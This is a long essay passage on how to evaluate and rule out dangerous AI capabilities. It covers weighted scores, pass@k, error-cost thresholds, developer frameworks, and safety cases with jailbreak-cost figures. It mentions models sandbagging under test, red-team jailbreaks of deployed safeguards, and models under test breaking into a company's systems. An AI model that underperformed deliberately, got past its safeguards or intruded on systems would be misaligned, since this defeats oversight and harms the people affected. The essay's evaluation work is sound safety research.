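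Suppose we change model B so that the prompt always works for the people who know it. B then gives a few people something close to control, while A gives everyone a small chance. Neither model is ahead on both dimensions, and Kikkert gives no way to weigh one against the other. An evaluator could report two numbers, but would need such a weighting to say which model is "more able".

Control also depends on more than the agent. In another of Kikkert's cases, an archer hits the only practice target that a hostile god hasn't bewitched. Kikkert says she has exercised her ability to hit targets, but not the ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings. The ability we are asking about determines which situations count as nearest.

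### A weighted index

The defender of a single scale can accept that models swap places and propose an average. A *weighted index* is

I(M) = Σ w(e, b) × s(M, X; e, b),

where the sum runs over the populations and budgets of interest and the weights w(e, b) add up to 1. This always puts the models in some order. But when two models swap places, the weights decide which of them comes out ahead. For models A and B, suppose we use only the results for one attempt and for 100. B wins if the one-attempt result gets more than about 96% of the weight, and A wins if it gets less.

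Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one set of weights. If 97% of a company's users try once and the other 3% try a hundred times, the company can use those shares as weights. The index is then the probability that a random user succeeds, and B ranks higher. At another company, where 10% of users try a hundred times, A ranks higher. Each ranking is correct for that company's users, so the claim "B is easier to get X from" is incomplete unless it specifies the users. Either company would have to recalculate if more people learned B's prompt.

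Often the choice of weights has no such basis. Chen and colleagues summarise each model by averaging its results at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 attempts. On MATH-500, GRPO beats the base model on this average, by 87.2% to 86.8%, although it is ahead only at 1, 2 and 4 attempts and behind at the other six budgets. If we averaged over every whole number of attempts from 1 to 256 instead, the base model would win by about three points, assuming that the curves run smoothly between the tested budgets. Doubling the budget at each step is a sensible way to draw a curve, but averaging those results gives one attempt as much weight as 256, which may not match anyone's needs.

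Pass@k turns out to be a weighted index of another kind. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ per attempt, and prove that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all reliability levels τ, with weights set by k. At k = 1 every τ counts equally, but at k = 100, 87% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.02. This is why a model with a 2% chance of solving each problem does so well at 100 attempts.

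The ranking of real models can depend on how reliably they must solve each problem. Suppose a problem counts as solved if the model gets it right at least a fraction τ of the time. On a set of integration problems, a model trained with GRPO solved 66% at τ = 0.2, and a model trained with another algorithm, KL-Cov, solved 62%. At τ = 0.8, the GRPO model solved 49% and the KL-Cov model solved 56%. The GRPO model is also about one percentage point ahead when each gets a single attempt per problem, but the KL-Cov model suits someone who requires at least 80% reliability on each problem.

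### One hidden trait

Another reply borrows from psychology and lets the data do the weighting. A *latent-trait model* explains many test results by a few quantities that nobody observes directly, such as a pupil's mathematical ability. A version with one trait might set

s(M, X; e, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d))),

where θ is the model's level of the trait, d is the difficulty of getting X with that population and budget, and a is a positive number for how sharply success depends on the trait. A statistician estimates all of these together from the results, and θ becomes the model's score.

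With this formula, a model with a higher θ has a better chance of success for every population and every budget. The formula therefore assumes that the order of the models never changes, which is what the defender needed to show. If we fitted it to models A and B, the estimated traits would put them in the wrong order either at one attempt or at 100. The poor fit would at least reveal a problem, and a second trait could fix it, but each model would then have two scores.

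A single trait may also measure something other than what its name suggests. A measurement is *construct valid* if it reflects the quantity it's meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on results from a public leaderboard of language models. In a standard latent-factor analysis, one factor dominated, and it appeared to be largely a proxy for the models' size. Kearns then built a statistical model that separates size from capabilities. In this model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the test results, with some measurement error. It fitted the data better than the standard analysis when the comparison accounted for each statistical model's complexity. It also predicted results on held-out tests better than a rival method that extracts capabilities from test scores but ignores measurement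 error.

A proxy for size can still help predict performance, because larger models usually do better. But it won't distinguish two models of the same size that differ in how people can reach a capability, such as an ordinary model and a copy that Hofstätter and colleagues trained to hide a capability behind a password. Kearns's findings bear only indirectly on reachability, because the leaderboard results don't show how scores change with who is trying or for how long. The findings do show that a dominant factor isn't enough to establish that a single capability lies behind the scores.

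### When one score is enough

If a decision concerns only one population and one budget, the evaluator needs only the value of s for that population and budget. If the budget varies but the population and the degree cut-off don't, the evaluator needs only the smallest sufficient budget.

In other cases, an evaluator can check whether the models keep their order over the range that matters. Dragoi and colleagues prove that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every τ, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. The same argument works with people in place of problems, if Cover@τ is the share of people who succeed with probability at least τ on each attempt. Model A covers everyone up to τ = 0.02 and nobody above it, while B covers 10% of people up to τ = 0.5, so neither model's Cover@τ is at least as high as the other's at every τ.

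Failing the test doesn't prove that two models' pass@k ranking will reverse as k grows. Dragoi and colleagues compare a model that solves each problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second model covers more problems when τ is above 0.5, but the two have equal pass@1, and the first has higher pass@k at every larger k.

Testing only the smallest and largest budgets can miss changes in the models' order between them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model trained with the REINFORCE algorithm led its base model at one attempt, trailed at 16, led again at 128 and trailed at 256. An evaluator who tested only 1 and 128 attempts would have seen no change in order. The competition has only 30 problems, so some of these changes may be noise.

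When two models with similar success rates swap ranks, the change may not matter in practice. At five and six attempts, models A and B both succeed about 10% of the time, so someone who needs at least an even chance would reject both. A rough index can also help select models for further testing. A laboratory with time to test only ten of its hundred models thoroughly could choose most of the ten by average score, and the rest from models that score low on average but very high for one population or budget.

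## Ruling out a dangerous capability

A laboratory may test ten models thoroughly and never get any of them to do X. If X is helping someone make a biological weapon, the laboratory still has to decide whether other people would fail too. It needs two cut-offs for this. The degree cut-off t is the chance of success at which "can" becomes true. The confidence cut-off c is how probable it must be that the model reaches t before the laboratory acts as if it does. So the laboratory should act as if model M can do X when

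Pr(s(M, X; e, b) ≥ t) > c,

where s is the success function, and e and b are the people and the budget that the laboratory is worried about.

Lowering either cut-off makes the laboratory more cautious, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that attackers would succeed 0.1% of the time, a 25% chance that they would succeed 5% of the time, and a 5% chance that they would succeed 60% of the time. The probability that the model reaches the degree cut-off t is then 5% if t is 50%, and 30% if t is 1%. If the probability cut-off c is 10%, she treats the model as capable only when t is 1%. If c is 1%, she treats it as capable at either value of t.

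Now suppose further tests convince her that the true figure is 5%. The answer is "no" if the degree cut-off t is 50% and "yes" if t is 1%, whatever the confidence cut-off c. More testing can make c irrelevant, but it can't determine where t should be set.

### The cost of each mistake

The confidence cut-off should depend on what mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the model reaches the degree cut-off. If the laboratory treats the model as capable and it isn't, the laboratory has made a false yes, and pays for delays and precautions that nobody needed. Call that cost A. If it treats the model as harmless and it isn't, it has made a false no, at cost B. Both costs are measured against what the right decision would have cost, so a right decision counts as zero. The expected costs are

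treating the model as capable: (1 − p) × A

treating the model as not capable: p × B

The first is smaller when (1 − p) × A < p × B, which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B).

If a false no is 99 times as bad as a false yes, the confidence cut-off is 0.01. The laboratory should then take precautions even if it is 98% sure that the model can't do X. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a catastrophe, though they do have to say roughly how many times worse it is than a delay.

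Real laboratories choose among several precautions, each with its own cut-off. Suppose that a capable model would cause 100 units of harm if the laboratory did nothing. Monitoring causes a loss of 1 unit and halves the expected harm, while halting development causes a loss of 21 units and prevents all of the harm. Monitoring is better than doing nothing once p, the probability that the model is capable, exceeds 2%, but halting is better than monitoring only once p exceeds 40%. At p = 10%, the laboratory should monitor the model and continue development. It could then fairly say that it "treats the model as capable" when deciding whether to monitor, but not when deciding whether to halt.

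### Whether scientists should set the cut-off

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that making value judgements about consequences like these is part of a scientist's job. Scientists have to accept hypotheses, and since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner said that how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

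Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept it, and leave decisions to the people who have to act. His main reason was that one hypothesis bears on many decisions. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be high enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children, so a scientist who simply accepts that the batch is safe can't serve both purposes.

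Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis about it.

Jeffrey seems right that evaluators should publish a probability. The same test results may inform one company's decision to offer a model through a chat interface and another's to release a model's weights, which can't be undone. A published probability lets each company apply its own cut-off. It also lets outsiders check the decision, which matters because a false yes mostly hurts the developer and a false no mostly hurts the public. If the developer publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whose interests it considered.

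But an evaluator can't entirely ignore the consequences of a mistake. She has to decide when to stop testing and whether her automated judge should count a borderline answer as a success. It would be strange to make those decisions the same way for belt buckles as for biological weapons, where a mistake could do far more harm.

### What a clean test record is worth

One success refutes the claim that a model can't do X, but to rule X out, a safety evaluation must show that nobody in the threat model could elicit it within their budget. Showing that an average member of the population would fail isn't enough, because a few people could still succeed almost at once.

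Consider the simplest case, in which an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts, all with the same unknown success rate p, and none succeeds. The probability of this is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that 300 failures leave plausible, she sets that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

She can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any large number of trials n, the bound is close to 3/n.

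A bound of 1% may be far too weak. If the true rate is one in 10,000, all 300 attempts will fail about 97% of the time, yet a million attempts would yield about 100 successes. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need nearly 30,000 attempts without a success.

The 95% here isn't the probability that the rate is below 1%. It means that if the rate were 1% or more, so long a run of failures would happen at most about 5% of the time. To get a probability that she can compare with c, the evaluator needs a starting opinion. Suppose she begins by thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 300 failures, the probability that the rate exceeds 1% is

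0.99^301 ≈ 4.9%.

If her degree cut-off is 1% per attempt and her confidence cut-off is 0.01, she should keep treating the model as capable until it has failed 458 times in a row.

The number of tests also has to grow with the attacker's budget. Suppose an attacker has k attempts, and the evaluator wants to show with 95% confidence that his chance of at least one success is below one half. The highest rate she can tolerate satisfies (1 − p)^k = 0.5, and she needs n failures such that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Dividing the logarithms gives

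n / k = log 0.05 / log 0.5 ≈ 4.3.

The tester therefore needs more than four times as many attempts as the attacker has. To show that the attacker's chance of success is below 1%, she needs about 298 times as many, or about 298,000 failures if the attacker gets 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues forecast from a smaller set of queries, which reduces the testing needed but adds forecasting errors.

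Lack of independence between trials is a bigger problem than their number. Three hundred attempts that vary one prompt are weak evidence about a different prompt that nobody on the team has thought of. When the threat model concerns what groups of people could achieve, each group's work is closer to one trial than to many. If ten expert teams try and all fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of such teams would succeed.

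### Arguing from a stronger tester

Evaluators therefore rarely rely on counting failures alone. They can instead use testers who know everything the attackers know and have better access and more time. If these testers fail, the attackers would probably fail too. The testers don't need to be a representative sample of attackers, but they do need to be better placed than the attackers in every respect that matters. For example, a team of expert prompters who know no biology may miss something that a biologist would soon ask about.

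The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is partly a standard for this kind of test. It is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The code commits those companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skills of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario. They must also match the tools and software they expect people to use with the model.

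The Code therefore ties elicitation to a threat model, but it gives no figures for the misuse actors' skills or budgets. It does give such figures for model theft. Developers' security must hold against certain outside groups that might try to steal a model, and the European Commission describes such a group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. A company could describe in the same detail the people it expects to try to elicit X.

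The tests might be much shorter than the attack they are meant to rule out. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most model evaluations. Five testers would put in 100 days of work in that time, while ten attackers working for three months, or about 60 business days, would put in 600. The testers could make up for this with better access, since the Code entitles them to internal details of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. But somebody would have to argue that this access is worth 500 days of work.

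In the version of this approach in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could extract from the model. They use its strongest settings, the best harness available and a version that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also train the model further, because an attacker could. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later.

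OpenAI also uses evidence that takes less effort to gather. It sets threshold scores on automated tests in advance, and if a model falls below them, an internal committee may conclude that the model lacks the capability. This is reasonable if the capability always requires the skills that the tests measure. A model that can't find simple flaws in software, for example, is unlikely to find difficult ones. This reasoning applies only to low scores, because a high score on simple flaws doesn't show that a model can find difficult ones.

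### "Cannot rule out"

Developers have begun to act when this kind of evidence can't rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for proof that the model has it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an early case. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help with biological weapons to require them.

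OpenAI used similar language about Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its framework has two levels for cyber capabilities, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it satisfies either of these conditions:

- without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called *zero-days*, of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

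On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out this level. It tightened security, monitored the model's actions in training and testing, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

This fits the error-cost rule well. OpenAI was uncertain, the precautions were burdensome but bearable, and a false no could have been disastrous. But the announcement contains no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether "cannot rule out" meant 2% or 40%. The phrase is also nearly useless if taken literally, since 300 failures can't rule out a success rate of one in 10,000. It makes sense only as shorthand for a probability above some confidence cut-off, and OpenAI could have published both the probability and the cut-off.

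By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach Critical "with the right tools and access". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test that nobody had planted. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

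These successes are much stronger evidence that the model has the capability than any number of failures would have been that it lacks it. But the Critical level requires success against "many" systems, and the published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI reached its conclusion by judging all the evidence together, which is probably unavoidable when the definition contains no numbers.

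The definition of Critical had been disputed before. In July, OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One expert in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought that on a plain reading those models had already reached Critical, because they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several zero-days. But the wording was open to dispute, for instance over the requirement to exploit flaws of all severity levels. OpenAI held in August that GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models had reached only High.

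More tests might not have settled this. Two people could agree on everything the models did at Hugging Face and still disagree about whether it was enough for Critical, because the definition sets no minimum success rate or number of systems. Their disagreement would be about the degree cut-off, while "cannot rule out" concerns the confidence cut-off. Axios reported later in August that the company planned to revise the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A clearer degree cut-off would be a useful addition.

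### Ten runs on a practice network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack a practice network from start to finish. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later test. Ten runs is a small sample, and whether it is large enough depends on the question.

Scores of 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 are each enough to show that the model's success rate under the test conditions is above 1%. If the rate were only 1%, three or more successes would occur in about one of every 9,000 sets of ten runs. But the scores don't show whether the model succeeds at least half the time. With 95% confidence, 3 out of 10 is compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with any rate from about 26% to 88%. The scores also don't show that the model improved, because two sets of ten runs would differ by three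 or more successes about a quarter of the time even if the success rate stayed at about one half.

If all ten runs had failed, AISI would have learned much less, since a model with a 25% success rate would fail all ten about one time in 18. Failures in a small test are therefore poor grounds for dropping precautions, even though successes can be good grounds for taking them. Even if the model were certain to succeed on the practice network, that would not show how it would do against a real one, where the owners may notice an intruder and shut it out.

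### Naming the attackers

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns models that could help people with a basic technical education with existing weapons, while CB-2 concerns models that could help more skilled people with new ones. *CB Threat Models* reports that, in the wording used for Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview didn't reach CB-2, partly because the model was bad at judging how complicated an experiment should be.

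OpenAI's biological thresholds also differ in who the model helps. The High threshold covers helping novices make known weapons, while the Critical threshold includes helping an expert make a new one.

The second of these involves greater potential harm, but the two aren't points on one scale, because the people also differ in what they need from a model. An expert can use a model that is wrong half the time if she can spot the errors, whereas a beginner may act on them. A model might therefore give experts real help before it gives beginners any, so an evaluator who found that it didn't help beginners couldn't infer that it wouldn't help experts.

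The named attackers can also change while the model stays the same. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for new weapons to more closely track the threat it was worried about, and called the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, the test changed from whether a model could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing to whether it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

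A model can help an expert team a good deal without replacing a world-leading specialist, so a "no" under the newer wording doesn't imply a "no" under the older one. Comparing Anthropic's finding for Mythos Preview with its later finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 also falls short therefore depends on knowing which wording each one used. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the later question as whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised expertise. The review also notes how far the finding depends on labour-intensive evaluations, which makes large numbers of trials hard to run where they are most needed to support a "no".

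### Whether strong elicitation exaggerates the danger

One might object that these tests are unfair, because few criminals have a version of the model that never refuses, a team of engineers and an unlimited computing budget. If OpenAI's best people need a month to get a model to do X, it seems misleading to announce that the model "can" do X when the threat being assessed is lone amateurs.

The objection is right about positive findings. If the strongest tester can get X from the model, amateurs might still fail. The tester's result supports a conclusion about weaker attackers only when she fails. When she succeeds, the evaluator has to test again with people and access more like those in the threat model, and consider how much the model adds to what such people could do without it. Safeguards on the released product are also a reason to think that attackers can't reach the capability, but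 the evaluator needs separate evidence that they work.

But the objection isn't a convincing reason for weaker tests. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no small team can elicit everything the internet will after release, so thresholds have to allow for others going further. Attackers have more time, and they can copy one another's prompts.

Some developers' tests have also been too weak by their own standards. In a 2024 review of its safety policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and choosing the best, or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models. But ordinary users might try these techniques, so a test without them doesn't adequately cover even ordinary use.

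A model that can tell it is being tested may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. More attempts don't help much, because they may all fail for the same reason. Under its framework, OpenAI must either find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have done. If it takes the second option, OpenAI stops trying to measure the capability and acts as if the model has it.

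### Whether every model would count as capable

A second worry is that no one can ever be 99% sure of anything about a language model. With a confidence cut-off of 0.01, every model would then count as capable, so the label would not distinguish one model from another.

The worry is correct if the degree cut-off, t, has dropped to nearly zero. A cut-off just above zero would count even UNIFORM, the program that picks its tokens at random, as able to design a weapon. The remedy is to set t at the chance of success that would make a real difference to the danger, given the attackers in question and their budget.

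A low confidence cut-off doesn't have the same result, because evidence can bring a probability below 1%. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model has the capability. She runs a test that would reveal it 90% of the time if it were there and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

That is just above the cut-off. A second test of the same quality, with an independent chance of missing the capability, would lower it to about 0.1%. If each test revealed the capability only half the time, she would need four. So she can clear a model, but only with good tests that don't all miss the capability for the same reason.

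A low cut-off also does less damage when acting on a "yes" takes little effort. Under the company policy *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, the company first runs simple benchmarks with deliberately low thresholds, and a model that exceeds them then comes under a fuller set of measures. Many false alarms at the first stage are acceptable if each only creates some extra work.

A threshold that every new model passes is no longer useful for choosing between models. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, and its second kept only the top two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, points out that any decent model would by then have reached at least the second-lowest level, and that everyone accepted releasing models at that level. It still describes the change as a loss, because the lower levels helped people think about how capable different models were. That is a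 fair use for a scale, but it is separate from deciding whether to release a model.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its "AI R&D-4" threshold, which concerns automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already committed to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Under the error-cost rule, this is the right choice when writing a report is a small burden compared with the harm of a false "no". However, the yes-or-no answer then no longer decides whether Anthropic writes a report.

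A good enough score on a single general measure could be a reason to begin expensive tests for a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared capability thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to compare across models, but a poor score would be weak grounds for skipping the tests, because a model can be unremarkable in general and very good at one dangerous subject. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* allows for this by applying its fuller measures to any model the company has trained on more biological data than is usual for a language model, however low the model's benchmark scores are.

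## Judging misuse risk in a deployed system

A company that finds a dangerous capability in a model may still release the model, because most users will reach it only through the company's safeguards. The company can train the model to refuse, run programs called *classifiers* that block harmful requests and answers, and ban people who keep making suspicious requests. The risk of misuse then depends on whether people can use the capability through the product, which is a different question from whether the model has it.

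Harding and Sharadin separate the two questions by imagining a perfect content filter. Whenever the model is about to produce malware, for example, the filter stops it from reaching the user. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability to write malware, but that the combined system of model and filter lacks it. They compare the filtered model to a vase in thick, secure bubble wrap, which you can't break while it's wrapped.

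A filtered model is an easier case than the perfectly tuned model that never attempts hate speech, because tuning changes the model's parameters and a filter doesn't. But someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter, so the claim "can't get malware from it" may be true only of customers, who have to go through the filter.

People may also be able to do something with a model's help that the model can't do by itself. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it alone. The model might explain error messages, for example, while they do the rest.

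Real filters sometimes fail. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* is one that works on most or all harmful requests of a given kind. A developer needs to know how much effort it takes to find one, and whether that is difficult enough to prevent harm.

### From effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could answer both questions. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's safety case is meant to show that an AI assistant doesn't raise expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year, above a chosen limit. It assumes tests have already shown that the assistant is dangerous without safeguards, so the whole argument depends on how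 well the safeguards work.

They define a *novice* as an attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A *misuse attempt* is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way.

The developer first measures how much effort misuse takes. Experts on the threat write harmful requests that a malicious user would want to make, and paid testers try to get the guarded assistant to fulfil them. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting past the safeguards. The testers keep their accounts even when they would normally be banned, because constant bans would interrupt the work. A separate team measures how long a ban would delay a user, and the developer adds that time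 to the curves.

Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards and pay them well for succeeding, so that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. The testers couldn't own shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to look safe. The testers could take the requests in any order, whereas a real attacker would need some answers before others.

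Next, an *uplift model* turns these curves into an estimate of harm. Its inputs are:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year;
- *D*, the expected damage from each successful attempt;
- *f(t)*, the distribution of how long people are willing to spend on an attempt;
- *p*(none, *t*) and *p*(pre, *t*), the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds with no assistant and with an unguarded one;
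- *Q*, the number of harmful requests per day an attacker would make to the unguarded assistant;
- *E(r)*, the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for *r* requests.

Only *E(r)* comes from the testers' curves. Experts estimate the rest, partly from tests of the unguarded model. For each scenario, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

and the uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, apparently by mistake.) The success curve for the guarded assistant comes from

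p(post, r/Q + E(r)) = p(pre, r/Q).

In other words, the attacker gets the same help as from an unguarded assistant, but later.

In an invented example, there are 20 attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. To avoid the integral, we can assume that an attempt has no chance of success before a threshold number of days and a 10% chance from then on. With an unguarded assistant, reaching the threshold takes 60 days, or 180 requests at three a day. If getting past the safeguards for all 180 requests adds 90 days, reaching it with the guarded assistant takes 150 days.

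| Scenario | Days needed | Attackers who would persist that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 | 5% | $100 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 60 | 40% | $800 million |
| Guarded assistant | 150 | 10% | $200 million |

The assistant adds $700 million a year in expected harm without safeguards and $100 million with them. If the limit is $150 million, the developer may release the version with safeguards. The developer still applies a cut-off, but to expected harm instead of to anyone's chance of eliciting X.

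The answer depends heavily on guesses about attackers. If 20% of them would persist for 150 days, the guarded assistant would add $300 million, twice the limit, and no test of the safeguards would reveal this. Clymer and colleagues admit that they use a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They assume, among other things, that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. They accept that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can choose conservative versions.

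The developer keeps testing after release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that pre-release results soon go out of date, because new ways past the safeguards will appear and more people will look for them. In the safety case, testers keep searching for these methods, including on social media and black markets. If they find that harm is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

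Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still had to carry out the rest of their projects. A month would be much too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

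### Dollars, hours and a margin

Several organisations have published figures on how well real safeguards hold up, but the figures measure different things. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. These estimates are rather like C@τ measured in dollars.

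| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably over $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs is too large to dismiss as noise. But the figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold. Even $14,000 is less than half the budget that Clymer and colleagues' novice might have. The leaderboard is good evidence about which safeguards are weaker, but it doesn't show that a novice couldn't afford to break the stronger ones.

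Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December, that his team at AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every model it tried. The team needed about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. Of two models released six months apart, the earlier took about ten minutes and the later more than seven hours.

The time also varied within one model, from about five hours for a narrow class of biological requests to about ten minutes for other harmful ones, because companies put much more work into guarding against the first kind. A single figure for the effort needed to jailbreak the model would hide this difference. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and these times come from a team that had been doing this work for two years.

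The "safety margin" that Anthropic describes for Claude Fable 5 consists of harmless or low-risk requests that the classifiers block on purpose, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger than for its earlier models. The error-cost rule supports that choice if turning away an honest programmer does much less harm than helping an attacker. However, the margin isn't a measure of effort, so its size can't be used to estimate how many hours an attacker would need.

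Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks comes closer to measuring effort. It gives each jailbreak a level from 0 to 4, based on four scores added together:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

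A public technique gets full marks on the last of these, while one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that gets the same output from the same model today rates zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the output gives attackers nothing they didn't already have.

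### Ten hours in a long project

Suppose a skilled person can get past any model's safeguards in about ten hours. Critics object that this would barely slow down anyone serious about building a biological weapon, which would take far longer. Ten hours is 1% of a 1,000-hour project. But the same delay would put off nearly everyone who wanted the model to save them half an hour on an abusive message. A ten-hour cut-off can't be right for both cases, and measuring the hours more accurately wouldn't change that.

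Developers should instead compare the effort of getting past the safeguards with the time the assistant saves. In the invented example, the unguarded assistant saves attackers 240 days, and the safeguards add back 90. If the safeguards added back only ten hours, attackers would need about 61 days instead of 60, and expected harm would stay close to $800 million a year. Clymer and colleagues' model makes this comparison automatically, because it adds the time attackers spend getting past safeguards to the time the project would take anyway.

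Misuse risk also depends on whether the ten hours are needed once or for every request. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, but if every request took ten hours, 180 requests would take 1,800 hours. That is 225 eight-hour days, nearly all of the 240 days that the assistant saves. The uplift model therefore uses a curve, E(r), rather than a simpler single figure for effort.

A count of hours leaves out some of what hinders an attacker. Someone looking for a way past the safeguards may have to send many suspicious requests, and the developer may notice and ban them or report them to the police. A beginner who gets wrong instructions could also waste months on them. These are good reasons to think safeguards hinder beginners by more than ten hours, but weaker reasons to think so for experts.

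### How sharing changes the score

So far each attacker has worked alone. Suppose that 10,000 people try to get past a product's safeguards, and each has an independent 0.001 chance of finding a way. On average, ten of them will succeed. The chance that nobody does is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

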